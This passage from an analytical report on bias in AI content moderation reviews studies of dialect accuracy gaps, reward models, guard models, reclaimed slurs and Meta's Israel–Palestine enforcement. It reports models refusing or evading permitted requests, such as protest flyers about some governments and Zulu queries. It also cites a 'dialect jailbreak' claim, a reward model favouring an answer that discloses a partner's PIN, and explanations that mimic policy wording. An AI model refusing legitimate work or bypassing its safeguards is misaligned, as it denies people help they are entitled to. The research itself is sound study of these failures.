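Besides stereotyping speakers of some dialects, models also make more mistakes on text written in those dialects. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested eight models on about 1,200 questions in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each written in both SAE and AAE. When the models reasoned step by step, their accuracy was between 1.5 and 5.7 percentage points lower in AAE. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 91.1% in SAE and 88.0% in AAE. Elle then looked for the cause at each stage of building and using a model.

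Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A tokenizer might keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into three tokens. Elle measured fertility, the average number of tokens per word, and found that AAE tweets needed slightly more tokens per word than their SAE versions (0.07 more). But in another set of texts, Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than SAE.

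Elle tested whether splitting words into tokens caused the lower accuracy by making nine models process the questions one character at a time, so that no word in either dialect kept its usual tokens. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. Splitting words when the models are used therefore doesn't explain the gap. It could still have contributed during training, because all nine models learned from text split in the usual way.

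During training, each text produces a gradient, a list of the changes to the model's internal numbers that would help it predict that text. Elle compared gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts push the model in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The two versions of a question had an average similarity of only 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two different questions in SAE.

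Elle's comparison does not quite support its conclusion that AAE content is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE content. Two SAE questions from the same benchmark share a format and a formal style, which probably makes their gradients similar whatever the topic. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters in an SAE question also lowered the similarity to 0.36, so the measure is very sensitive to spelling. A gradient can also differ without being less useful.

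The models' average prediction loss, a simpler measure, gives clearer evidence that they have difficulty with AAE. This loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was 0.56 higher for AAE than for SAE. Since e^−0.56 is about 0.57, the models gave AAE tokens, on geometric average, a little over half the probability they gave SAE tokens. This fits the scarcity of AAE that *Data Caricatures* found in pretraining corpora, but scarcity may not be the only cause. In a further test, AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random character changes and translations into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2, so the drop isn't just an effect of noisy text.

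In the last part of the study, ten reward models scored each correct answer twice, once after a question in SAE and once after the same question in AAE. On average, the scores were higher with SAE for programming questions and higher with AAE for logic and planning questions, but all the differences were small. When the models scored single tokens instead, tokens found only in dialect texts scored higher than tokens found only in SAE texts.

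These shifting preferences are hard to interpret, partly because developers use a reward model's scores to favour some answers to a question over others. If the model gives every answer to an AAE question a slightly lower score, the order of the answers stays the same and the bias may have little effect on training.

Elle concludes that the dialect tax accumulates at every stage. Elle found differences at each stage but trained no models, and acknowledges that the experiments cannot show when the disparity becomes part of a model.

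### Reward models and the dialect of an answer

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models in a way closer to their actual use. The researchers took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and used grammar and spelling rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American English (AAE). A reward model is correct when it gives the better answer the higher score. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAE versions, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them.

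Some of the mistakes concerned safety. One reward model preferred a refusal when a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in SAE, but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the request dropped the verb "is", as AAE allows. Another model made the opposite mistake with a question about where to have a sick dog put down. It preferred a sympathetic answer when the question was in SAE and a refusal when it was in AAE.

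The researchers also compared the scores of SAE texts with those of their AAE versions. On the rewritten benchmark, all 17 models scored SAE higher, mostly by a wide margin. On AAE that people had written themselves, mainly the paired tweets that Harvey and colleagues criticise, nine models scored AAE higher, six scored SAE higher and two showed no clear difference. The wide margins on the rewritten benchmark may therefore reflect low scores for awkward machine-made sentences. AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of text from one of the rewriting tools at only 3 out of 5. The tweets are not a fair test either, since they are not answers to anything and the reward models scored them without a prompt.

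Even when the prompt was in African American English (AAE), every reward model tested preferred an answer in Standard American English (SAE). Mire and colleagues see this as a harm because it steers conversations away from the user's dialect. But they also cite a study in which AAE speakers trusted a chatbot less when it used AAE than when it used SAE, which suggests that many users may not want a model to imitate their dialect.

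For moderation, the loss of accuracy matters more than the dialect of the reply. If a company uses such a reward model to tune a language model that then judges posts, the language model may also be less accurate at identifying harmful posts in AAE. Mire and colleagues did not train a model with these scores, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

### Stating an identity and using a dialect

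Training on preferences may also make models react to identity terms. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two models complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user stated an identity, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in AAE, Singaporean English or SAE.

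One model never refused. The other, Gemma 3, refused users who said they were Black 7.5 percentage points more often than users who said they were white. Users who wrote in African American English got refusals at almost the same rate as users who wrote in Standard American English. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training.

The reported counts suggest a simpler explanation, that stating an identity made Gemma 3 more evasive. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were explicit, and the rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma 3 evaded 95 times when the instruction was in plain SAE with no stated identity. It evaded 630 times when the user claimed to be Black and 848 times in total when the user claimed to be white or Singaporean. Among the dialects, AAE drew 116 evasions, more than plain SAE, and only Singaporean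 English drew fewer, with 16.

The difference between Black and white users remains, and it resembles Perspective's trouble with "I am a gay man". The results for dialect are much less certain, because each dialect had only one invented instruction, and the AAE one contained the garbled phrase "hit with a me". Answers to AAE instructions were also more negative in tone than answers to SAE ones, but only very slightly.

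### From stereotypes to moderation errors

Of these researchers, only Feng and colleagues changed the pretraining text and then measured the effect on a moderation task. The dialect studies measure stereotypes, reasoning or preferences, so their relevance to moderation has to be inferred. There is a reasonable case for that inference, because moderation models often start from the same pretrained models, and the partisan copies of RoBERTa kept some of their differences after training on identical labels.

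The size of a model's stereotype is a poor guide to the size of its moderation errors, because most matched-guise tests measure what the model infers about the writer, while moderation requires judging whether a post breaks a rule. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, dialect changed judgements of professional tone far more than judgements of toxicity. The gap for anger was in between, at 15 percentage points. Even the toxicity gap would be serious for a platform that removed every post its model labelled toxic, but it comes from only 20 pairs of messages that the researcher constructed.

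The direction of the errors is also uncertain. A model that links AAE with aggression should flag too many harmless posts. One that understands AAE poorly might do the same, or it might miss threats and insults that an AAE speaker would recognise at once. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested made both kinds of mistake.

A direct test would repeat the partisan experiment with dialect. Researchers would train copies of one model on text with different amounts and kinds of AAE, give them all the same labelled posts, and compare their false positive and false negative rates on AAE and SAE. None of these dialect studies did so. Audits of models already used for moderation can measure the errors but cannot trace them to the pretraining text.

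## Language models as moderators

A platform usually has to label new examples and retrain a toxicity classifier to change what it flags. A platform that moderates with a language model can instead add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Members of a group may use a slur about themselves in a friendly way." The model's decisions can still be biased, even if they no longer depend on the judgements of whoever labelled the old datasets, because the model has to work out what counts as friendly. It learned to do that from web text, labels and human preferences, all of which can be skewed.

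### From a written policy to a verdict

The platform's software puts the policy and the post into one prompt and asks whether the post breaks the policy. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*, for how well it would continue the prompt. ShieldGemma uses only the scores for "Yes" and "No":

P(violation) = exp(*z*(Yes)) / [exp(*z*(Yes)) + exp(*z*(No))].

If "Yes" is three times as likely as "No", the probability of a violation is 0.75. Editing the policy changes the prompt and therefore the two scores, but not the model's internal numbers, which Google set when it trained the model to judge content.

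Other guard models give a platform less to edit. Chance and Chang describe three. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, labels a text safe or unsafe and returns a code for one of 14 hazard categories. Omni-Moderation, from OpenAI, returns a score for each of several categories that OpenAI has defined, such as hate and harassment. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, answers three yes-or-no questions: whether a user's request to a chatbot is harmful, whether the chatbot's reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. WildGuard doesn't name the rule that a text breaks. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4o, by contrast, accepts any policy and answers in whatever format the prompt specifies.

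A written policy can work very well when the wording of a text is enough to classify it. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, needed to sort 13,524 chatbot replies into refusals and answers. It wrote criteria for each type of request and gave them to CoPE, a model built to apply written policies, which agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a held-out sample. Human judgement still shaped the result, because the Board had refined the wording of its criteria using 1,090 replies labelled by people. A refusal such as "I cannot fulfill that request" is also much easier to recognise than hate speech, which depends more on who is speaking and to whom.

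### Disagreement between systems

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested how much the choice of model matters when the models have no written rule to follow. They compared Perspective, four general-purpose models, Omni-Moderation and a similar service from the French company Mistral.

Each hostile test sentence combined the word "all" or "some", the name of a group, a hostile phrase and, in most cases, a call for exclusion or harm. Each of 125 groups appeared in the same 7,668 hostile sentences. The groups ranged from races and religions to "anti-vaxxers", and some of the names were slurs. Positive and neutral sentences brought the total to over 1.3 million.

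The average score for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 with Perspective to 0.94 with Mistral's service. The table shows the averages for two of the groups.

| System | Hostile sentences about Christians | Hostile sentences about "woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 |
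| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 |

Comparing scores down a column can mislead, because the systems don't share a scale. Fasching and Lelkes estimated that Omni-Moderation flags a text at about 0.40 and Mistral's service at about 0.63, so Omni-Moderation would flag a text it scored at 0.5, but Mistral's service would not. Comparisons along a row are safer. Omni-Moderation scored the same hostile phrases 0.40 lower when they were about "woke people" than when they were about Christians, while the gap for Mistral's service was 0.03. Some of Omni-Moderation's gap may be deliberate, since OpenAI's definition of hate lists religion among its grounds but not political opinion.

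Fasching and Lelkes also asked the general-purpose models for both a score and a yes-or-no verdict on whether each sentence was hate speech, and found that the score needed for a "yes" depended on the group. For Mistral Large, this threshold was about 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asians and over 0.6 for slurs against Black people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o classed nearly every sentence with the most severe anti-Black slur as hate speech, however low the score. A platform that used these verdicts would in effect apply a different threshold to each group.

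The systems disagreed about praise as well. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. When a positive sentence referred to Black people by a slur, Claude's average scores were between 0.855 and 0.998, and Omni-Moderation's were between 0.018 and 0.142. Fasching and Lelkes treat such sentences as disguised hate speech, but a Black speaker could mean some of them sincerely.

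The prompts deliberately gave no definition of hate speech, so the results show what each model classifies as hate speech by default. The models might agree more with a detailed policy. The test sentences were also simpler than real posts, and newer models have replaced most of those tested.

### Permitted speech about nine groups

Hostile sentences mainly test whether a system catches abuse. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked only at text that should stay up. They measured suppression for a group *g* by the ratio

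suppression(*g*) = FPR(*g*) / FPR(all texts).

A value of 1 means the service wrongly flags texts about the group at its overall rate. In the invented example from the first section, the false positive rate was 15% for AAE posts and 6% overall, which gives a ratio of 2.5. For services that return scores without a verdict, the researchers divided the median score of the group's permitted texts by the median for all permitted texts.

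They ran five services on about 544,000 comments and other short texts from existing moderation datasets, and on about 24,000 texts closer to what people write with AI, including summaries of films and television episodes. They counted a summary as permitted if the film or episode was rated suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds. Each text could be about one or more of nine groups: women, men, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people, white people, non-white people and disabled people. The table shows the group with the highest ratio for each service.

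| Service | Basis | Comments and other short texts | AI-related texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | scores | LGBT, 1.58 | men, 1.22 |
| Google's moderation service | scores | non-Christian, 1.20 | non-Christian, 3.58 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | flags | non-Christian, 2.19 | men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | flags | white, 2.33 | non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Claude with a moderation prompt | flags | white, 1.97 | men, 2.96 |

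OpenAI's service wrongly flagged only about 3% of the AI-related texts overall, so its ratio of 5.05 for men means that it wrongly flagged about 15% of the texts about men. Claude wrongly flagged 24.7% of them. The researchers read 50 wrongly flagged AI-related texts from each service and found violence in 29 of OpenAI's and 32 of Claude's. Many of these were summaries of films and episodes with shootings or other action. If the films tagged as being about men were more violent, the high ratios for men would partly reflect the violence in their plots.

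All five services were more likely to flag permitted text about non-Christian religions, or gave it higher scores, even in a regression that controlled for the text's length, its source, slurs and the other groups it concerned. Their reasons for flagging text also followed familiar stereotypes. They tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about straight or LGBT people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hate.

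Proebsting and colleagues attribute Perspective's low ratios to Jigsaw's long attention to the problem. Jigsaw's work on identity terms probably helped, but the comparison favours Perspective because about 82% of the short texts came from a dataset that Jigsaw had published. A ratio of median scores is also not the same as a ratio of wrong flags. On short template phrases such as "hug gay", where only the identity term changes, Perspective's median score for LGBT terms was still 3.6 times its overall median. OpenAI had trained its service on similar templates, and its ratio on this test fell to zero for most groups but was 3.59 for LGBT terms.

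### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are hard for a written policy to handle because the same sentence can be affectionate from one person and abusive from another. Chance and Chang audited how well language models distinguish the two uses, using 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur they call the f-word, and "bitch". At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, assuming that its author also belonged to the community. They used the majority judgement as each post's label, and about 59% of the 300 posts were labelled as reclaimed.

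One study tested eight models in pairs, each with a guard model and a general-purpose relative. The pairs were Omni-Moderation and GPT-4o, Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1, ShieldGemma and Gemma 2, and WildGuard and a model labeled WildChat in the study. Perspective served as a baseline.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, since a system that called every post reclaimed would be right 59% of the time. Chance and Chang therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

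κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which the model and the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if the model assigned its labels at random. If a model calls half of the posts reclaimed, it would agree with the annotators by chance on 0.59 × 0.5 + 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.5 of them. If it agrees on 65%, kappa is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.30. If it agrees on 45%, kappa is −0.10, which is worse than guessing. A system that calls everything reclaimed gets a kappa of zero.

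For the three slurs combined, the models' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for "bitch" and lowest for the n-word. Nearly every model scored below zero on the n-word, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached only 0.04. As a group, the guard models did no better than the general-purpose ones. Perspective scored near the bottom.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so its F1 for reclaimed use was zero and its accuracy was 37%. However, the Allen Institute designed it to judge requests to a chatbot rather than social media posts. The result is a good reason for a platform not to use WildGuard on posts, but it is weak evidence of how well the model does its intended job.

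Llama Guard 3 provides better evidence of the gap between a policy and its application. Its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people for their personal characteristics. Friendly use of a slur within the group it targets does not meet that definition, but the model flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, mostly as hate. The model had no information about the author, so even a perfect interpretation of the definition would not have let it classify these uses reliably.

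### Adding definitions to the prompt

Chance and Chang then tried to correct the models with a longer, more explicit prompt that defined reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or group identity, and derogatory use as disparaging. The prompt improved the labels of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but made those of Llama 3.1 and WildChat worse. They did not steer Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard, whose outputs did not vary with the prompt.

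Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 for reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the model became more lenient in general without getting better at distinguishing the two, and warn that it could now miss more real abuse.

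Their caution is reasonable, because a system that left up every post would have an F1 of 0.74 for reclaimed use (59% precision and 100% recall), which is higher than ShieldGemma's improved score. They overstate how uniform the fall was, though, since it was twice as large for reclaimed posts. The sentence may have helped the model sort the posts a little, but we can't tell from averages whether it did.

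The models' explanations changed more than their decisions did. Chance and Chang included the word "reclamatory" only in the longer prompt, and with that prompt it became the most characteristic term in the explanations for calling a use of the n-word derogatory. The models repeated the policy's vocabulary whichever way they decided, so a moderator who read only the explanation might think the model had applied the policy carefully. Chance and Chang count Omni-Moderation among the models that wrote explanations, but Fasching and Lelkes describe it as returning only scores and flags, so its results in this part of the audit are difficult to interpret.

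The audit has other weaknesses. Its corpus is small and entirely in English, and the corpus's creators rejected the kind of consensus label that Chance and Chang derived from it. The annotators had also been told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but only the longer prompt included this instruction, so some of the improvement may have come from it and not from the definitions.

Most of the models were also old by the time the audit appeared. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, and the audit used small versions of Llama and Gemma. A larger, newer model might account for context better, though the two current guard models in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* still classified text by its wording.

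### Political personas

A prompt often gives the model a role as well as a policy. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested whether the role can change the model's verdict on the same post. They had six open models answer the political compass test in the roles of 200,000 invented people. For each model, they kept 400 personas that produced extreme answers and had the model judge hateful posts and memes in those roles.

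Personas barely changed overall accuracy. On 10,000 posts, Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the six models, was right 78.0% of the time with no persona and 78.3% on average with one. But the choice of persona affected how often it flagged posts as hateful. It flagged 31.5% of posts with right-wing authoritarian personas and 36.7% with left-wing libertarian ones.

The differences were larger for 688 posts that attacked political groups, all of which the dataset labels as hateful. The table shows the percentage of these posts that Llama 3.1 70B flagged.

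| Target of the post | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6 | 51.0 |
| Left-wingers | 61.2 | 41.4 |
| Conservatives | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Republicans | 55.5 | 68.0 |
| Right-wingers | 63.1 | 75.9 |

The model caught more of the hate aimed at the persona's own side. Qwen 2.5 32B showed the same pattern, while the smallest text model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged more posts when given a left-wing persona, regardless of the target. On these posts, agreement between two personas from the same quadrant of the political compass averaged a kappa of 0.58 with the 70B model, compared with 0.41 for two personas from different quadrants. The test contained no harmless posts, so it shows which abuse the model missed but not whether a persona also led it to flag fair criticism of the persona's side.

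Feng and colleagues got a similar result by changing the training text, but here only the prompt changed. The model must have learned what left-wing and right-wing people tend to object to, and the prompt determined which view it applied.

In the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), team leader Gianluca Demartini warns of an "underlying risk" that language models will lean towards certain perspectives when they judge hateful comments. The experiment supports this for models with an assigned persona. It doesn't establish that models without one lean the same way, and few platforms would choose a persona for its extreme politics. More practically, changing the prompt can alter who gets protection while barely affecting accuracy.

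### Refusals in different languages

A language model can also fail as a moderator by refusing to answer. Fasching and Lelkes found that Mistral Large often refused to score sentences that contained slurs. In a chatbot, refusals are also a form of moderation, because they stop a text before anyone can post it. Two studies from 2026 found that these refusals depend on the language of the request and the country it concerns.

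Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent sensitive questions and statements to 15 models in 13 languages for *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper presented at a security conference in February 2026. They drew from a pool of 1,118 items about politics, religion, sexuality, hate and other risky subjects, and used internet connections that appeared to come from 12 countries. They sorted more than 700,000 replies into outright refusals ("hard moderation") and evasive, partial or misleading answers ("soft moderation").

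German had the highest rate of outright refusal, at 13.3%, and a soft moderation rate of 14.3%. Zulu had a lower rate of outright refusal, about 9%, but a soft moderation rate of 24.9%. The combined rate ranged from 22.4% in Portuguese to 33.8% in Zulu. Zulu speakers were therefore more likely to receive an incomplete or evasive answer, which is harder to notice than a refusal.

The measured rate of soft moderation depends heavily on which model judges the replies. Lipphardt and colleagues used three models as judges. Their own classifier flagged soft moderation in 53.9% of replies, while Gemini and a GPT model each flagged it in about 16%. The classifier also flagged a reply that disagreed with the statement that gay people are a burden on society, which many people would call a direct answer. If the judges were also less reliable in Zulu than in German, that alone could produce some of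 the gap between the languages.

### Refusals to criticise governments

In March 2026 the Oversight Board asked ten commercial models, all in English, to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The Board made each request five times from an internet address in Australia, with the cloud providers' additional safety filters switched off.

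The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The Board also counted a limerick without criticism as a refusal, because the prompt asked for criticism. According to the Associated Press' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and Charles III but declined to write them against the leaders of Thailand, Saudi Arabia and China. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion about a government instead, refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries.

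The models behind these averages differed widely. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* reports that xAI's Grok 4 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused no flyers, while Claude, Llama and DeepSeek accounted for much of the gap. The ten countries were chosen deliberately, so the figures don't describe restrictive and permissive countries in general.

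### Whether training data causes the refusals

Neither study shows that training data is the cause. Lipphardt and colleagues speculate that models were trained on too little Zulu to judge what is acceptable and so err on the side of caution. They also speculate that a tokenizer may split harmless Zulu words into pieces that resemble banned ones, or that the bias is intentional. They tested none of these explanations.

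Some of the researchers' results suggest causes other than training data. For questions about religion in China, DeepSeek V3 refused or evaded 41.4% of the time through the company's online service, but only about 24% of the time when the researchers ran the downloadable version on their own computers. If the two versions are the same model, the company must be adding something to the online service. The location of the request also affected moderation. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than half of the items about German politics when the request came from India and about 29% when it came from Brazil.

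The Oversight Board lists biases in the training data, later tuning and deliberate restrictions as possible causes of the models' refusals, and says it cannot determine which apply. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused to write a flyer against the king, but the Board warns that such explanations are unreliable. Refusals might also come from training meant to protect users, since models that advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country often mentioned the danger to the protester.

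Some indirect evidence suggests that training text influences a model's answers. The Next Web describes a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT, asked in English whether China is a democracy, answered that it is not generally considered one. Asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition. This difference could arise if the model had learned from Chinese and English texts with different views, though the study concerns the content of answers, not refusals. A comparison of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash suggests that choices made later in development matter more. The models belong to the same generation, yet Pro refused the flyer about the Thai king and Flash refused no flyers.

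## From score to removal on a large platform

A social media platform applies the same models to almost everything its users post, so small differences in error rates between groups can add up to many thousands of wrong removals. Much of the public evidence about this comes from Meta's platforms, Facebook and Instagram.

*Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) describes how Facebook handles terrorist content. As with the hate speech classifiers in the first section, the software acts by itself only when its confidence is very high. Otherwise, posts with higher scores reach specialist reviewers sooner.

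### One threshold, unequal removals

Suppose a platform automatically removes every post that scores above 0.9, and that 1% of one group's permitted posts and 2% of another's score that high. If each group writes a million permitted posts, the platform wrongly removes 10,000 from the first group and 20,000 from the second, even though it applies the same rule to both.

Raising the removal threshold reduces wrongful removals in both groups but may not close the relative gap between them. This can happen, for example, if the two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width and the second group's curve is slightly higher up the scale. If the platform raises the threshold until only 0.1% of the first group's permitted posts exceed it, about 0.24% of the second group's still will. With a million permitted posts in each group, the platform wrongly removes 1,000 from the first and 2,400 from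 the second. Far fewer people lose a post than before, but the ratio between the groups has grown from 2 to 2.4. The platform also misses more real violations.

Penalties can widen the gap further. Many platforms record a strike against an account for each removed post and restrict accounts that collect several. If *p* is the chance that the platform wrongly removes a permitted post, the chance that someone who writes 50 permitted posts gets at least three wrong strikes is

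P = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ − 50*p*(1 − *p*)⁴⁹ − 1,225*p*²(1 − *p*)⁴⁸.

This comes to 1.4% when *p* is 1% and 7.8% when *p* is 2%, so doubling the error rate makes a wrongful restriction more than five times as likely. The formula assumes that mistakes occur at random, but in practice they probably fall repeatedly on people who write about the same sensitive subject.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, and the company wrongly removes less than 0.1% of them worldwide. That rate allows up to 100 million wrong removals for every 100 billion pieces. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

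Meta calls this figure "enforcement precision", but calculates it by dividing its mistakes by everything people produce, most of which no moderator would consider removing. Precision usually means the share of removals that are correct. A platform that removed 0.4% of all content, and was wrong about a quarter of those removals, would have a precision of 75%, yet it could report that it had wrongly removed only 0.1% of content. The figure also combines every language and country.

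### The BSR review of May 2021

The most detailed public account of unequal enforcement on Meta's platforms concerns a few weeks in 2021. Protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, led to an eleven-day war between Israel and Hamas, the group that governs Gaza. The fighting killed 254 Palestinians and 12 people in Israel, according to an account quoted in *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts censored on Facebook. Civil society groups complained to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech and about antisemitic posts and incitement that stayed up.

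In September 2021 the Oversight Board recommended an independent examination of whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, including by automated means. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which published its findings as *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022). BSR studied internal data and individual cases, and interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the company's decisions.

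BSR found that Meta wrongly removed some content and failed to remove some violating content in both Arabic and Hebrew. Wrongful removals per user were higher in Arabic, while failures to remove violating content were more common in Hebrew. Meta's systems also detected potentially violating posts without a user report at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew.

One reason was that Meta had a hostile speech classifier for Arabic but none for Hebrew. The classifier could score an Arabic post without anyone reporting it, while hostile speech in Hebrew was more likely to stay up until someone did. The lack of a Hebrew classifier spared Hebrew speakers some wrong removals but exposed the targets of Hebrew abuse to more of it. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

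BSR suspected that the Arabic classifiers made more mistakes with the Palestinian dialect. The dialect is less common than some others, and the classifiers were trained on the decisions of human reviewers, who sometimes lacked the language skills or cultural knowledge to judge posts written in it. The classifiers would probably repeat those reviewers' mistakes.

Human reviewers could not reliably correct these errors. BSR thought Meta might not have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. Hebrew reviewers rarely had this problem, because Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel. Meta also had too few reviewers in both languages, and on peak days the workload rose to as much as ten times its normal level.

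Some of the best-known failures were not caused by trained models. A contractor added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. This hid posts with the hashtag from search results, although people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. A separate technical fault stopped Instagram users around the world from resharing posts in their stories on 5 and 6 May. Both failures would have looked like censorship to a Palestinian user, as would the errors of a biased classifier.

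BSR also found that wrong removals had lasting effects. Users collected false strikes that made their posts and accounts less visible, at a time when journalists and activists particularly needed an audience. Meta cancelled the strikes of users who appealed successfully, but users who didn't appeal kept theirs.

### How strong BSR's evidence is

BSR published no error rates because the data Meta had shared did not meet its standards for detailed disclosure. BSR also had no figures for how much content in each language broke the rules, and Meta had no measure of under-enforcement. The finding about Hebrew is therefore based on interviews, internal documents and known gaps in Meta's tools and staff.

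The comparison of wrong removals per user needs care as well, because

wrong removals per user = permitted posts per user × false positive rate.

Suppose the false positive rate is 1% in both languages, but Arabic speakers write 40 permitted posts each during the crisis and Hebrew speakers write 20. Arabic speakers would have twice as many wrong removals per user (0.4 against 0.2), even though the system was equally accurate for both. BSR adjusted for the number of speakers but did not report adjusting for how much they posted.

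This means the figure can't show how much of the disparity came from a less accurate classifier, though the disparity still harmed Palestinians, who lost more posts. BSR lists the classifier's errors and the poor routing by dialect as possible causes for Meta to investigate.

### Intent and effect

BSR found several cases at Meta of unintentional bias, which it defines as policies or processes that may look neutral but affect some people differently. It found no intentional bias in the company as a whole or among individual employees.

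The clearest case is Meta's written policy on dangerous individuals and organisations, which banned praise of designated groups, including Hamas, with no exception for praise of what they did as a government. Palestinians in Gaza live under Hamas, so they were more likely than Israelis to break this rule in ordinary talk about politics. Violations also carried especially severe penalties.

American law contributed to the problem. Meta must comply with US rules on support for designated terrorist organisations, and legal lists of such organisations around the world focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. A former Meta employee told Elswah that the company built its own list by combining those of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and adopted their bias.

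This is historical bias, like that of the terrorism classifiers in the first section. Better training data could have reduced Meta's mistakes but not this part of the disparity.

### Meta's reply and the Hebrew classifier

BSR made 21 recommendations. In *Meta Response: Israel and Palestine Due Diligence Exercise*, Meta (2022) promised to carry out ten of them and parts of four more, and to study whether another six were feasible. It declined one, which was to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. Meta adds in a footnote that the reply is not an admission and does not mean the company accepts BSR's findings or methods.

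By then Meta had launched a Hebrew hostile speech classifier. In *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact*, Sissons, Meta's director of human rights, expected it to significantly improve how the company handled sudden rises in violating content. Meta had also begun to require its own experts to approve new blocked keywords, which should prevent another mistake like #AlAqsa.

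The launch closed the most obvious gap, but it did not show how well the new classifier worked. Meta warned in its reply that accurate classifiers need large amounts of training data, which makes them harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages. Paul (2024), in *Israel/OPT*, reports for The Guardian that internal documents contained no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew, although Meta had a system for evaluating its Arabic moderation. Meta answered that it checked accuracy in Hebrew in several ways, including through Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors.

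Dialects were harder to address. BSR had asked Meta to consider a dialect-specific Arabic classifier. Meta said it had begun experiments, but the classifier it described would identify a post's dialect to help send it to a suitable reviewer. That could improve human decisions, but it would not by itself correct a hostile speech classifier that misjudges Palestinian Arabic, particularly when the system acts without human review.

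Two years later, in *Meta Update: Israel and Palestine Human Rights Due Diligence*, Meta (2024) counted ten recommendations as complete and five as in progress. It planned no further updates on the other six, four of which it said it had already met by September 2022. Routing by dialect was still in progress, more than three years after the crisis. Meta had concluded from an internal assessment that specialised routing would make its Arabic moderation more precise for the most serious content, which supports BSR's suspicion that the existing routing caused mistakes.

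Meta had made more progress on the written rule. In January 2024 it replaced the ban on "praise" with a narrower ban on "glorification", and it now allows more discussion of designated groups in contexts such as elections and peace agreements. This policy change could reduce removals that BSR's proposed classifier would not have prevented.

### Four languages with little training data

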